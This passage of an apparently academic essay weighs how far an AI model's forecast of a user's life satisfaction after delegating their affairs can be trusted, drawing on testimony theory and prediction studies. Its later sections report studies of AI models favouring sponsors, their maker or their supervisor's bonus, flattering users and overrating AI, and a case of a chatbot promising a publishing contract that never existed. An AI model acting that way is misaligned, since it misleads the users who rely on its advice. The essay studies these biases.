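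Harman gives a more precise account of when to rely on a later self's judgement. A student who thinks "tomorrow I'll be glad I studied, so I should study" reasons well. Harman compares her with a fourteen-year-old girl who thinks, "If I have a baby now, I'll love it and be glad I had it, so I should." The girl's prediction is probably true, but her reasoning is bad.

The student and the girl will be glad for different reasons. The student will be glad because passing the exam matters more than a film, which is already true tonight. The girl will be glad because she will love a particular child, and that love will make it reasonable for her to prefer the life that contains him. She does not have this reason yet. She could later say, without contradicting herself, that she is glad to have her son and that having a child at fourteen was a bad choice. Harman calls love like this a reasonable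 attachment. People can also form a reasonable attachment to their own character, and prefer the life that made them who they are even if another would have gone better.

Suppose an assistant moves its user to Lisbon, where she meets the person she marries. Three years later she may be deeply glad she delegated, since otherwise she would never have met her spouse. Her gladness is reasonable, but it would be a poor reason for her or anyone else to delegate now, because she might have met someone equally dear by staying at home.

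When people judge their own lives, Harman recommends asking what the judgement is based on rather than distrusting it. If the witness mainly says that otherwise she wouldn't have her son, the listener should discount her judgement. If she has considered what she gained, what she lost and what the alternative would have been like, the listener can learn from her. Even she has lived only one of the two lives, though, and Harman mentions that people may belittle or idealise what they missed.

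A bare score doesn't allow the sort of questioning that a conversation does. The assistant could partly make up for this by predicting the user's reasons as well as their rating. "You will rate your life 8, mostly because you will have more time with your children" is more useful than "8", since the user already cares about time with their children. A prediction that they would rate it 8 mainly because they could no longer imagine living otherwise should carry little weight.

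### What a margin of error leaves out

Ji doubts that any improvement in prediction can deal with this. Under radical uncertainty, the value of an outcome may itself change as a person lives through it. Ji warns against scores that make this uncertainty look like ignorance of a fact that better prediction could supply. As a remedy, Ji proposes "existential honesty", which would require a system to make clear what it cannot know, which values it presupposes and which alternatives it leaves out.

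A margin of error would not satisfy this requirement. If the assistant changed its forecast from 8 to "between 6 and 9", the person would know more about how far the rating might miss, but not about whether a high rating from their later self is a reason to accept now. Ji also notes that the same recommendation affects people differently. Someone with a family, professionals and a community to consult can treat it as one piece of advice among many, but for a person with few trusted guides it may become their main picture of their future.

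Ji is right about what the margin leaves out, but the prediction could still be useful. If the assistant had a good record and had predicted 3 for the delegated life, almost anyone would have a reason to decline it, whatever they thought about changing selves. Few people would accept lasting misery because their values might change, so forecasts of misery are easier to use than forecasts of contentment.

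### Evidence or assurance

Philosophers of testimony disagree about what a listener gets when someone tells them something. On the evidence view, a person's word is evidence in the same general way that a footprint is evidence of who has passed by. If a friend says she is glad she emigrated, her saying so makes it more likely that she is, because she is in a position to know and has no motive to lie.

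Defenders of the assurance view, among them Richard Moran, object that a speaker takes responsibility for what she says, while a footprint does not. When the friend tells the woman that Norway suited her, the friend invites the woman to take her word for it and answers for its truth. If the friend was careless or lying, the woman has been wronged and not just unlucky. Critics reply that answering for a claim does not make it true, and that a sincere person with poor judgment may still be a bad guide.

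The critics have the stronger argument if someone only wants to know how a delegated life will turn out. But assurance still has practical value, because people who must answer for what they say have a reason to be careful, and their listeners know whom to go back to.

Recent work on AI mostly denies that a language model can give an assurance. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) says that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Its output resembles what people write when they vouch for something, but no speaker takes responsibility for it. The paper leaves room for people or institutions to take up the output and measure, review and correct it. So the company that sells the assistant could stand behind the forecast, for example by promising to pay for a customer to go back to running their own affairs if they wanted to. The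 customer would then have an assurance from the company that the courts could enforce.

Users may still feel that they have been given testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants by default. They argue with chatbots, get frustrated by evasive answers, and cite the answers to others. Designers encourage this by having the systems write in the first person and apologise for mistakes. Researchers and developers may keep to a "mere source" stance, treating every output as data to check. The paper relies partly on asking readers to examine their own habits, so it does not establish how common each attitude is.

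Ji recounts the case of a man who treated a chatbot's messages as promises. A security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time, spent months discussing them with the chatbot. Its messages included an offer of a publishing contract, with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% share of royalties, and directions to a real place in his town where an agent would meet him to sign. Nobody came, and he eventually printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to seek an explanation from someone who could answer for the messages.

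### Why a forecast needs a track record

If no one vouches for a forecast, it is more like an instrument reading than a friend's testimony. A thermometer can't feel warmth, but we rely on it because its readings have matched the temperature in the past, or because someone checked it against instruments whose readings had. Without such evidence, we have no particular reason to trust its reading, however precise it looks.

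Many philosophers think a listener can believe what a person tells them unless there is a reason for doubt, without first investigating the speaker's record. Others think the listener needs positive grounds for believing the speaker. Both sides can agree that people usually know how their own lives are going, and Harman concludes that it is generally reasonable to rely on what they tell us about it. A person who had delegated for three years would deserve some of this trust, subject to the questions about attachment, but the assistant's forecast would not, because the assistant has not led the life it describes.

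*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes a standard that does not depend on whether machines have beliefs or intentions. It takes two requirements from work on human testimony: the source must be competent, and it must respond to the needs of those who depend on it. It adds a third, that users must be able in practice to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. This last requirement draws on Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be right and also show some detectable sign of being right. A forecast of 8 has no such sign on its own, but a comparison of the system's last thousand forecasts with the results would provide one.

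A likelihood ratio measures what such a record adds. It is how many times more likely a statement is to be made if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an assistant had predicted approval for 90 of every 100 customers who later approved of delegating, and for 60 of every 100 who did not. The likelihood ratio for a prediction of approval would be 90/60, or 1.5. A new customer who put their own chance of approving at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would multiply those odds by 1.5 and get a chance of 60%. If the assistant predicted approval for everyone, the ratio would be 1 and the prediction would provide no evidence, even if most customers later approved.

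The record also has to be for the right kind of question. An assistant may have correctly predicted thousands of times which film its user would enjoy, or which meeting they would want to cancel, but this is weak evidence that it can predict how they will judge a delegated life three years from now, after they have changed. Still, a system's forecasts can be easier to check than a person's testimony. Someone who emigrates usually does so once, so a listener can rarely check how well their advice has worked for others. A system that made the same kind of forecast for thousands of people could build up a record that no friend could match, and would then deserve more confidence than a stranger's sincere word.

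### Where the number comes from

Until a record exists, the person can at least ask what the forecast is based on. The best basis would be reports from people who had lived a delegated life for years. The forecast would then pass on their testimony, giving the most weight to the customers most like the person. This is the closest an assistant could come to the role of the stranger in Gilbert's experiments.

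Such reports would still come from people who had chosen to delegate, and who may have been more inclined than others to enjoy it. Bloom describes a study by the economist Steven Levitt that avoided this problem. Visitors to a website who were undecided about something important, such as leaving a job or a partner, flipped a virtual coin, with heads meaning they should make the change. The site recorded more than 20,000 flips. People who got heads were more likely to make the change, and they later reported being happier than people who got tails. Because chance determined who got heads, a difference in temperament cannot easily explain the result. Levitt followed people for only six months and the study covered many kinds of change, so it isn't direct evidence about delegation. But a company could use the same method with undecided customers.

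Nobody has yet delegated to a product like Muse for three years, so an assistant that predicts an 8 today must extrapolate from other cases. It might draw on retired people, soldiers, people whose spouses manage everything, and the user's own past. People reason this way too. The Stanford entry cites Zimmerman and Ullman, who argue that someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make an informed decision about an unfamiliar yellow one. The inference is sound if the new fruit is a grape. It is unclear whether a delegated life is more like retirement, which many people enjoy, or the loss of control that comes with illness, which few do. The assistant has more comparisons to choose from than any person has, and its forecast will depend heavily on which ones it uses, so a person should ask to see them.

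A company could also present the forecast as a conversation with the user's future self. Researchers have already built chatbots that play a person's older self. Someone considering the offer might read, "I was nervous too, but I haven't missed doing my own accounts once." This looks like the testimony the forecast was supposed to replace, since it describes the life and gives a personal assurance.

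Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, examines the related puzzle of what to make of language models' statements about their own minds. Šekrst traced where such statements come from and found that the standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the mass of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used to train them later. Models asked to write a diary from their own point of view often describe a human lifestyle. Šekrst argues that whether such statements are evidence for what they report depends on two conditions from the theory of testimony, reference and causation. Roughly, the words have to be about the thing in question, and that thing has to have helped cause them.

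A simulated future self cannot meet the condition about causation, because the three years of delegated life have not happened and so cannot have caused any remark about the accounts. The remark may still express a sound prediction, but only as sound as the extrapolation that produced it. Phrasing the prediction in the first person makes it no sounder and harder to examine. If the user asks the simulated self why it is content, the reply will be more generated text, whereas a real witness could draw on something that had happened to them. A person offered this conversation would do better to ask for the prediction without the simulated self, along with the cases it came from.

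## How accurate such forecasts are

No one seems to have published a test of forecasts about a fully delegated life, because the products are too new. Researchers have tested predictions of how satisfied people are with life now, how they would answer other survey questions, what will happen to them over the coming decades, and which medical treatment they would choose. The assistant's task is harder because it has to predict, several years ahead, how one person will rate their life after a change that may alter how they judge it.

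### Guessing how satisfied someone is today

In the closest tests, AI predicts how people rate their life satisfaction now, not how they will rate it later. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, drawn from the World Values Survey. The profiles covered matters such as income, health and education, and the models had to predict how satisfied each person was with life on a scale from 1 to 10.

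The two best models, versions of GPT and Llama, missed the real answer by 1.57 points on average, and the worst missed by 1.80. Ordinary linear regression, which adds up a person's characteristics with a fixed weight for each, missed by 1.37. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to other respondents' real answers. Still, a company with ratings from thousands of customers might get better forecasts from a simple formula than from an AI assistant.

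All the methods were most accurate for people who rated their lives between 6 and 8, and least accurate for those at 4 or below. The language models had particular trouble with the least satisfied. So the average error probably understates how far off a forecast would be for someone whom delegating would make miserable.

### What such errors do to a gap of one point

The assistant predicts 8 for delegating and 7 for declining, a gap smaller than any of these average errors. The gap could still be right, because errors in the two predictions may cancel. An assistant that mistakes a person for someone more cheerful will overrate both of their possible lives by about the same amount. If each prediction has errors with a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of

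σ√(2(1 − ρ))

An average miss of 1.6 points corresponds to a σ of about 2 if the errors follow a bell curve. The table shows the chance that a person would actually rate the delegated life higher when the forecast favours it by one point. It assumes that the errors favour neither life and that no other information is available.

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the error in the gap | Chance that the delegated life would get the higher rating |
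|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 87% |

These chances are probably too high, because a rating three years away should be harder to predict than today's. Nobody can measure the correlation for an individual either, but how high it is will depend on how well the assistant models the effects that the act of delegating has on people.

### The weight given to freedom

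Respondents to the World Values Survey also rate how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over their lives, and those who report more tend to be more satisfied. All four models gave this rating less weight than the real answers justified. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this as a failure to fully reflect the psychological harm of low autonomy.

This error matters more here than in most forecasts, because loss of control is an obvious possible drawback of a delegated life. It would also mainly affect one of the assistant's two predictions, so it would not cancel out when the two are compared. Suppose delegating lowers a person's sense of freedom by three steps on the survey's scale, and each step lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points, but the assistant assumes only 0.15. It will then overrate the delegated life by 0.45 points. A predicted gap of 1 point should have been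 0.55, and the 69% in the middle row of the table falls to 61%.

The survey shows only that freedom and satisfaction go together. Being satisfied may make people feel freer, in which case losing some control would reduce satisfaction less than the survey suggests. Delegating might even increase someone's sense of freedom if errands made them feel trapped. The models also exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction, so they would overstate the benefit of an assistant that kept its user employed and reminded them to see a doctor.

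Newer models may weigh these things differently. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six of them in September 2026 on data from 93,901 people in the same survey programme. All six slightly overstated the effect of income on satisfaction, which the earlier models had understated, although the two studies measured this effect differently. Powdthavee reports how much predictions vary among people who feel they have little or a lot of control, but not how much weight the models give to control, so we don't know whether current models still underweight freedom.

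Pataranutaporn and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows one way extrapolating to an unfamiliar life can go wrong. They gave the models invented research papers about pairs of fictional experiences, such as having a dinosaur companion and listening to unicorn voices. According to the papers, one experience in each pair raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. The researchers then asked the models about five more experiences, whose wording shifted gradually from one experience in the pair to the other.

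The satisfaction predictions from the versions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly with the wording, although the models had no evidence about the cases in between. When the researchers swapped which experience was the good one, the predictions reversed. Claude's predictions moved much less. A forecast about delegation could similarly depend on whether the description sounds more like having excellent staff or like losing one's independence.

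### Why compressed predictions fail the unusual person

Powdthavee mainly studied how widely predictions of life satisfaction vary, and found that language models predict people to be more alike than they are. Among people with similar incomes, actual life satisfaction had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The figure for predictions was 1.64 with Gemini 3.8 Flash (24% lower) and 0.86 with GPT-5.6 Luna (60% lower), and the other four models fell in between.

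Suppose an assistant cannot distinguish between ten people. After three years of delegating, nine of them would rate their lives 8, and the tenth, who hates having decisions made for her, would rate hers 3. The assistant may predict the average, 7.5, for everyone, which gives an average error of only 0.9 points. But if all ten would have rated a life they ran themselves 7, the assistant has told them all that they would be better off delegating, which is wrong for the tenth.

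A good forecaster's predictions should be somewhat compressed, meaning that they vary less than the real ratings. Powdthavee found that regression compressed its predictions too. If a system's predictions are right on average at every level, so that people predicted to give a 6 average 6, the standard deviation of the predictions equals that of the real ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two. A system whose predictions correlate 0.5 with real ratings should spread them half as widely as those ratings. Stretching the predictions to bring their spread closer to that of the real ratings would make them less accurate.

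Reading the resulting number as a description of one person is a mistake. A forecast that "nine in ten people like you would give 8, and one in ten would give 3" would be much more useful to the woman in the example than 7.5. She might recognise that she belongs to the minority, because she knows how she felt when a relative managed her money or a tour guide planned her days.

A range matters especially if delegating reduces people's sense of control, because life satisfaction in the survey varied 45% more among people who felt they had little control than among those who felt they had a lot. All six models reproduced the direction of this difference, but an individual can't tell from this which end of the range they will be at.

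### Does knowing more about the person help?

An assistant with years of someone's messages has far more information about them than a survey profile contains. Research on digital twins tests how much such information improves predictions. A digital twin is a language model that uses a large amount of information about one real person to answer new questions as that person would.

In the best-known test, Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. AI twins of these people, built from the interviews and surveys, scored 0.86 at predicting their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). The score is each twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers,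 a twin that matched 69% of them would score 0.86. Twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.74, so a large part of the score did not depend on knowing the individual. On economic games the score was 0.66.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, is more discouraging. They built twins from people's answers to several hundred questions and compared them with the same people on 164 outcomes. Kinzinger and Hartmann give the average accuracies:

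| What produced the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.9% |
| A model that knew nothing about the person | 73.4% |
| A model that knew 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| A model that had the person's full record | 74.8% |

Using the full record made the twins almost no more accurate than using the demographic facts alone. It did more to raise the correlation between twins and people, which measures whether people who score high have twins that score high, but the correlation was still only about 0.2. A company could truthfully advertise 75% accuracy for such a system, though nearly all of that accuracy would come from guessing what people in general would say.

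Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. They gave models up to 766 facts and answers about each person and had them predict the answers to 183 withheld questions. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale earns 83%. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. In one comparison, a model given the full record was 10.8 points more accurate than a model given no information about the person.

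The improvement is real, but it is weaker evidence about values than about circumstances, because fewer than 4% of the withheld questions concerned attitudes, values and personality, while almost 40% concerned housing or migration. It is easier to infer facts about someone's home from their income and family than how they would take to a new way of living. All the answers also came from the same year. However, the data licence restricted the researchers to fairly small models that ran on their own hardware, and the strongest current models might do better.

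An assistant would learn about its user mostly from what they write. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models can use a person's writing to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. Many predictions stayed close to the average person's scores, or to what the model would guess about anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one. The paper warns that a low average error does not by itself show that a model has captured the individual.

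A person's past decisions may contain predictive information that a language model fails to use. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's moral decisions as examples and asked them to predict more. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples for each person reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another. So an assistant that only reads its user's history may forecast worse than a system trained to predict that user.

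Matching someone's present answers is also different from predicting how a change would affect them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that matched people's answers about 88% as consistently as people matched their own, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. Powdthavee cites research that found only a weak link between how realistic a model's simulated answers look and how well it predicts the effects of an experiment. He also cites work that found models can rank effects correctly by size while getting the sizes wrong. An assistant might therefore be right that delegating would help one person more than another, but wrong that either would gain a whole point.

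### Predicting events years ahead

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict later events in people's lives, whereas digital twins answer questions about the present. They wrote out the lives of 65,606 Germans as lists of events, such as starting a job, marrying or receiving a diagnosis, and trained a language model on four-fifths of the lists. They then gave the model the beginning of each remaining list and had it predict what came next.

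The model named the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Its main advantage was in timing, since it got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. Its predictions of when a particular kind of event would next happen were off by 4.2 years on average. The model was also better than the older methods at forecasting the rest of a person's life, which covered 23 years on average.

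These are real forecasts across years, unlike the results of the studies of satisfaction and digital twins. But most of the events follow a recognisable timetable set by schooling, employment or biology. In a related task, the researchers inserted an event that did not belong into a person's sequence of life events and asked the model to find it. The model found misplaced events in military service and education almost every time, but had most trouble with marriages and divorces, whose timing varies more from person to person. A decision to stop running one's own affairs seems closer to a divorce than to leaving school, and it was not among the 20 types of event the model covered.

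Liu and colleagues also had the model reconstruct life satisfaction from the events in a life, and it reproduced the average fall in satisfaction after a diagnosis. The model was given those events, whereas a forecast of how satisfied one person will be several years after a choice has to be made without them. The model also produces a single future instead of a range with probabilities. Liu and colleagues consider a measure of uncertainty critical before anyone uses such a system for decisions about individuals.

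### Forecasting what patients would choose

Medicine has a longer history of trying to predict preferences. When a patient cannot communicate, doctors often ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. The usual estimate is that relatives predict the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to work out what people of the patient's age, sex and background tend to want.

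A personalised patient preference predictor would also use the patient's own emails, medical records and earlier decisions. The philosopher Brian Earp and others proposed it, partly to answer the complaint that demographic averages do not respect the individual. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early prototype was right up to 70.6% of the time. The prototype's developers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had doubted that such a tool could overcome its technical problems soon.

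*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports a similar result for GPT-4, which correctly predicted 70.5% of people's choices between treatments after seeing some of their other choices. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, then levelled off. These systems are about as accurate as relatives, which would be valuable for a patient with no relatives to ask but is a modest standard for someone who can still speak for themselves. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no predictor had entered ordinary clinical use 18 years after the first was proposed.

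Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personal data help only if they bear on the decision. If a patient once wrote about life support, her family should read what she wrote and know when and to whom she wrote it. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will base its prediction on patterns from other people, but the prediction will appear to reflect her own views. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the patient's statements and show them word for word.

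Someone considering delegation could use such a tool too. An old message in which they complained about a holiday that someone else had planned hour by hour might tell them more than a score. In medicine, families want to know what the patient thought before losing capacity, and her own words may tell them. The argument is weaker for delegation, because the assistant has to predict what its user will think after a change, and nothing the user wrote beforehand can settle that.

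### Learning from people who have not yet adapted

Doctors face a version of this difficulty when they rely on what healthy people say about illness. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose posts consistently suggest that they would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal cord injury. Many people with such an injury find life better than they had expected. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think a "successful" algorithm would repeat the mistake, because it would accurately predict what people say before they have adapted.

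Earp and colleagues reply that any predictor has to be compared with what is available now. Relatives and advance directives also rely on what patients said beforehand, and few people would ignore every directive because its author might have adapted. This is a good reply for an unconscious patient, because somebody must decide today, but it doesn't help the assistant, which is supposed to forecast the person's later view. If the assistant learned mainly from people imagining a life run by AI, it would predict what its user imagines now.

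If a system learned from people with spinal cord injuries, its predictions would not have to reflect the fears of people without them. Earp and colleagues note a remaining difficulty: a patient who recovers may have changed so much that they give a different answer than they would have before. This makes the assistant's forecast easier to check than to use. It can be compared with the person's later answer, but the earlier person may have had no reason to accept that answer.

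### How well people forecast their own satisfaction

People also fail to foresee adaptation when the change has already begun. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction with what the same people reported five years later. The forecasts came from people's first interview after they had married, separated or divorced, lost a spouse, become unemployed or become disabled.

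Newlyweds expected to be more satisfied with their lives years later than they turned out to be, while people who had been through something bad expected to be less satisfied than they turned out to be, according to the news service idw. In a summary of the study, the researchers attribute these errors at least partly to people not foreseeing how they would adapt to marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability. In one respect, the study is closer to the assistant's task than any of the tests of AI, because it compares forecasts of life satisfaction with ratings years later. But people made these forecasts after the change had happened, so they had more experience to go on than someone deciding whether to delegate would have.

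People also often mispredict their satisfaction when there is no major change. An undated report by the magazine GOOD describes a study in which 3,793 American adults predicted their future life satisfaction, then reported their actual satisfaction about ten years later. Of these, 48% had been too optimistic and 22% too pessimistic. People can misjudge how strongly they will feel and still know which of two lives would suit them better, and these studies did not test that. The errors therefore do not by themselves show that people should trust the assistant over themselves, even though learning from another person's experience can work better than imagination.

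No study appears to have compared people's forecasts of their own later ratings with an AI system's forecasts of the same ratings, so there is no direct evidence about which would be more accurate. The person knows how satisfied they are now, which the models in the survey studies had to predict. The assistant could in principle learn from thousands of other people's later reports, once they exist. The survey respondents had also answered before any model predicted their answers, so the predictions could not have influenced them, whereas a forecast given to someone about to delegate might influence their later rating. Until someone runs the comparison, a person who expects to dislike delegating has no good reason to give up that expectation just because the assistant forecasts a rating one point higher for delegating.

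## How to discount for the forecaster's interests

The calculation that gave a one-point gap a 69% chance of favouring the right life assumed that the assistant's errors lean neither way. But the company that sells the assistant has a conflict of interest, because it earns more if the person delegates, whether or not the forecast is true. This can bias the forecast even if nobody at the company lies. There are many defensible ways to forecast a life that hardly anyone has led, and the company can keep the ones that make delegating look good.

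Bias can also come from sources other than money. Developers train assistants to give answers that users like, and a model might favour AI for reasons nobody intended. To judge how much these biases matter, the person needs to know how often the assistant would predict approval for someone who will not approve.

### What a biased forecast is worth

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that they will approve of a delegated life. They then consult an honest but imperfect forecaster, which predicts approval for 80% of the people who will approve and for 20% of those who will not. A prediction of approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and raises the person's odds of approving from even to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

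An interested forecaster predicts approval for 95% of the people who will approve and for 80% of those who will not. Its likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, so a prediction of approval raises a person's chance of approving from 50% to only about 54%. The table shows the results when each forecaster advises 200 people, half of whom would approve.

| | Honest forecaster | Interested forecaster |
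|---|---|---|
| People who hear "you will approve" | 100 | 175 |
| Those among them who do approve | 80 (80%) | 95 (54%) |
| People who hear "you will not approve" | 100 | 25 |
| Those among them who approve after all | 20 (20%) | 5 (20%) |

A warning lowers the chance to 20% whichever forecaster gives it. A company would get the interested forecaster's figures by taking the honest forecaster's predictions and changing three in every four warnings to predictions of approval. The 25 remaining warnings are a fair sample of the original 100, so each is as reliable as before. A person can therefore trust a seller's warning as much as an honest forecaster's, while heavily discounting the seller's predictions of approval.

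This holds only if the company drops warnings at random. If it drops the mildest ones first, the remaining warnings deserve more weight than an honest forecaster's would. If it has its own reasons to warn people, such as moving them to a more expensive plan, its warnings deserve less weight.

The interested forecaster could even look better than the honest one in an advertisement, because it correctly predicted approval for 95% of the satisfied customers, while the honest one did so for only 80%. A buyer should ask what the company predicted for the dissatisfied customers.

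The person usually will not know which kind of forecaster they have. If they think the two kinds are equally likely, a prediction of approval has a likelihood ratio of 87.5/50, or 1.75, and raises the chance of approval to 64%. This is a little below the midpoint between 54% and 80% because interested forecasters predict approval more often, so a prediction of approval is more likely to have come from one of them.

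If the person knew that the company always added half a point to its forecast of how they would rate the delegated life, they could subtract it and lose no information. But they don't know the size of the bias, and a company that expects customers to subtract half a point has a reason to add more.

### When both sides know about the interest

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something that a listener does not, and who sends a message before the listener acts. The action affects them both, but they prefer slightly different actions. In equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the expert reports only which of several ranges the information falls in.

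Suppose, for example, that the right amount of delegation for a person is somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The company knows the value and wants the person to delegate one unit more than is right for them. An exact message such as "4 is right for you" is not credible, because the company would also want to send it when the right value is 3. The company can credibly convey at most whether the value is below or above 3. Someone who hears "below 3" delegates 1.5, the middle of that range, and someone who hears "above 3" delegates 6.5. If the right value is exactly 3, the company wants the person to choose 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the company wanted the person to delegate 2.5 units more than is right, no message would be credible.

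A discouraging message narrows the range to three steps and an encouraging one to seven, the same asymmetry as in the table. Sobel and Crawford also showed that advice can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer, so the person has reason to care how far the company's interests diverge from theirs, as well as whether they do.

The model assumes that the listener knows about the expert's interest, allows for it perfectly, and deals with the expert only once. Such a listener might take "you will rate it 8" to mean little more than "you are not one of the people for whom this would go badly". But people who trust too easily will take an exact figure literally, and companies will go on supplying exact figures.

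### Money and the maker's interests

Companies that run assistants have commercial interests beyond subscriptions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion at the end of August. OpenAI designed ad selection to run separately from the system that writes the replies, which is a reason not to assume that whatever earns money also changes the answers.

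Models will, however, favour a sponsor if their operator asks them to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel assistant on a site with airline sponsors, and most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on twelve models. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two from OpenAI did so 53% of the time. So a company that wanted an encouraging forecaster could probably get one with a few sentences of instruction. Neither study shows that any company has done this.

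Some models favour their maker without being instructed to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. A few models answered as if the question were about the company's own prospects, which would explain some of the difference without bias. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a second task, where the company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet.

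Another of their experiments is closer to the choice about delegating. A user with an interesting job had an offer of better-paid but duller work, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when Anthropic was hiring. A user who saw one answer would have found real papers and fair-looking summaries, with no sign that another user would have got a different list.

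Betley and colleagues describe many of these biases as small. They developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies. But the results show that some current AI systems can make forecasts that favour the company that built them.

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, found a related bias towards whoever a model reports to. Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut an investment, and all saw a document showing that the chief executive would get a bonus if short-term income reached a target. When income was about to fall just short of the target, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to an outside auditor. This difference is only weakly significant. In a follow-up, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went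 to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. Five of the eight models showed the effect clearly when they reported to the chief executive.

These models were all working for someone inside a company, whereas a consumer assistant serves both a user and a developer. Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant biases its forecast of a user's later approval in ways that favour the developer's revenue, though it is reasonable to conjecture that it would.

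### Telling users what they hope to hear

The second source of bias is sycophancy. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so assistants trained on their preferences learn to agree, however the developer earns its money. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes this bias from the commercial one. A company whose income depends on keeping its users has a further reason not to correct it. Users can also like an answer that takes decisions away from them, as the ratings of disempowering exchanges showed.

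Sycophancy is well established in current AI systems, and it can bias a forecast for or against delegation. Someone who writes that they are exhausted and would love to hand everything over is likely to get a higher forecast than someone who writes that the idea horrifies them. Each forecast partly repeats what the person already felt, so if they treat it as new evidence, they count their own opinion twice.

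So even a warning needs a discount if the person sounded reluctant when they asked. The simplest precaution is to ask in neutral words, or to ask twice, once as an enthusiast and once as a sceptic. If the forecast is 8 the first time and 5 the second, the gap shows how much it depends on the person's tone. No study appears to have measured how tone affects forecasts of life satisfaction years ahead.

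### Do models favour AI itself?

The evidence for the third source is more recent and harder to apply. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models in three ways. They first asked for lists of the five best investments, subjects to study, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. It appeared in almost every list of subjects and start-ups, 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

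Trabelsi and colleagues treat this as a measure of prominence, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. AI may be a good field to study. Their questions also asked for the best options "right now" or used similar phrases, and other research has found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

The salary test compared models' estimates of pay with the figures in American government records. In 495 pairs of closely matched jobs, the job with an AI-related title paid 2.7% more on average. When the researchers changed only the title, an AI title raised the models' estimates by 10.2%. The models were right that AI jobs pay more, but they overestimated AI pay by about 7% relative to pay for similar jobs. In the third test, they also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes award, relative to similar computing programmes. All 11 models showed this bias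 towards AI in both tests.

If an assistant inflated its rating of a delegated life by the same 7%, an 8 should have been about 7.5, and half of the gap over the self-run life would disappear. But nobody has shown that the bias carries over. A model's answers about salaries and degrees measure its enthusiasm about AI as an industry, and it could overrate AI careers without overrating what it is like to have AI run your life.

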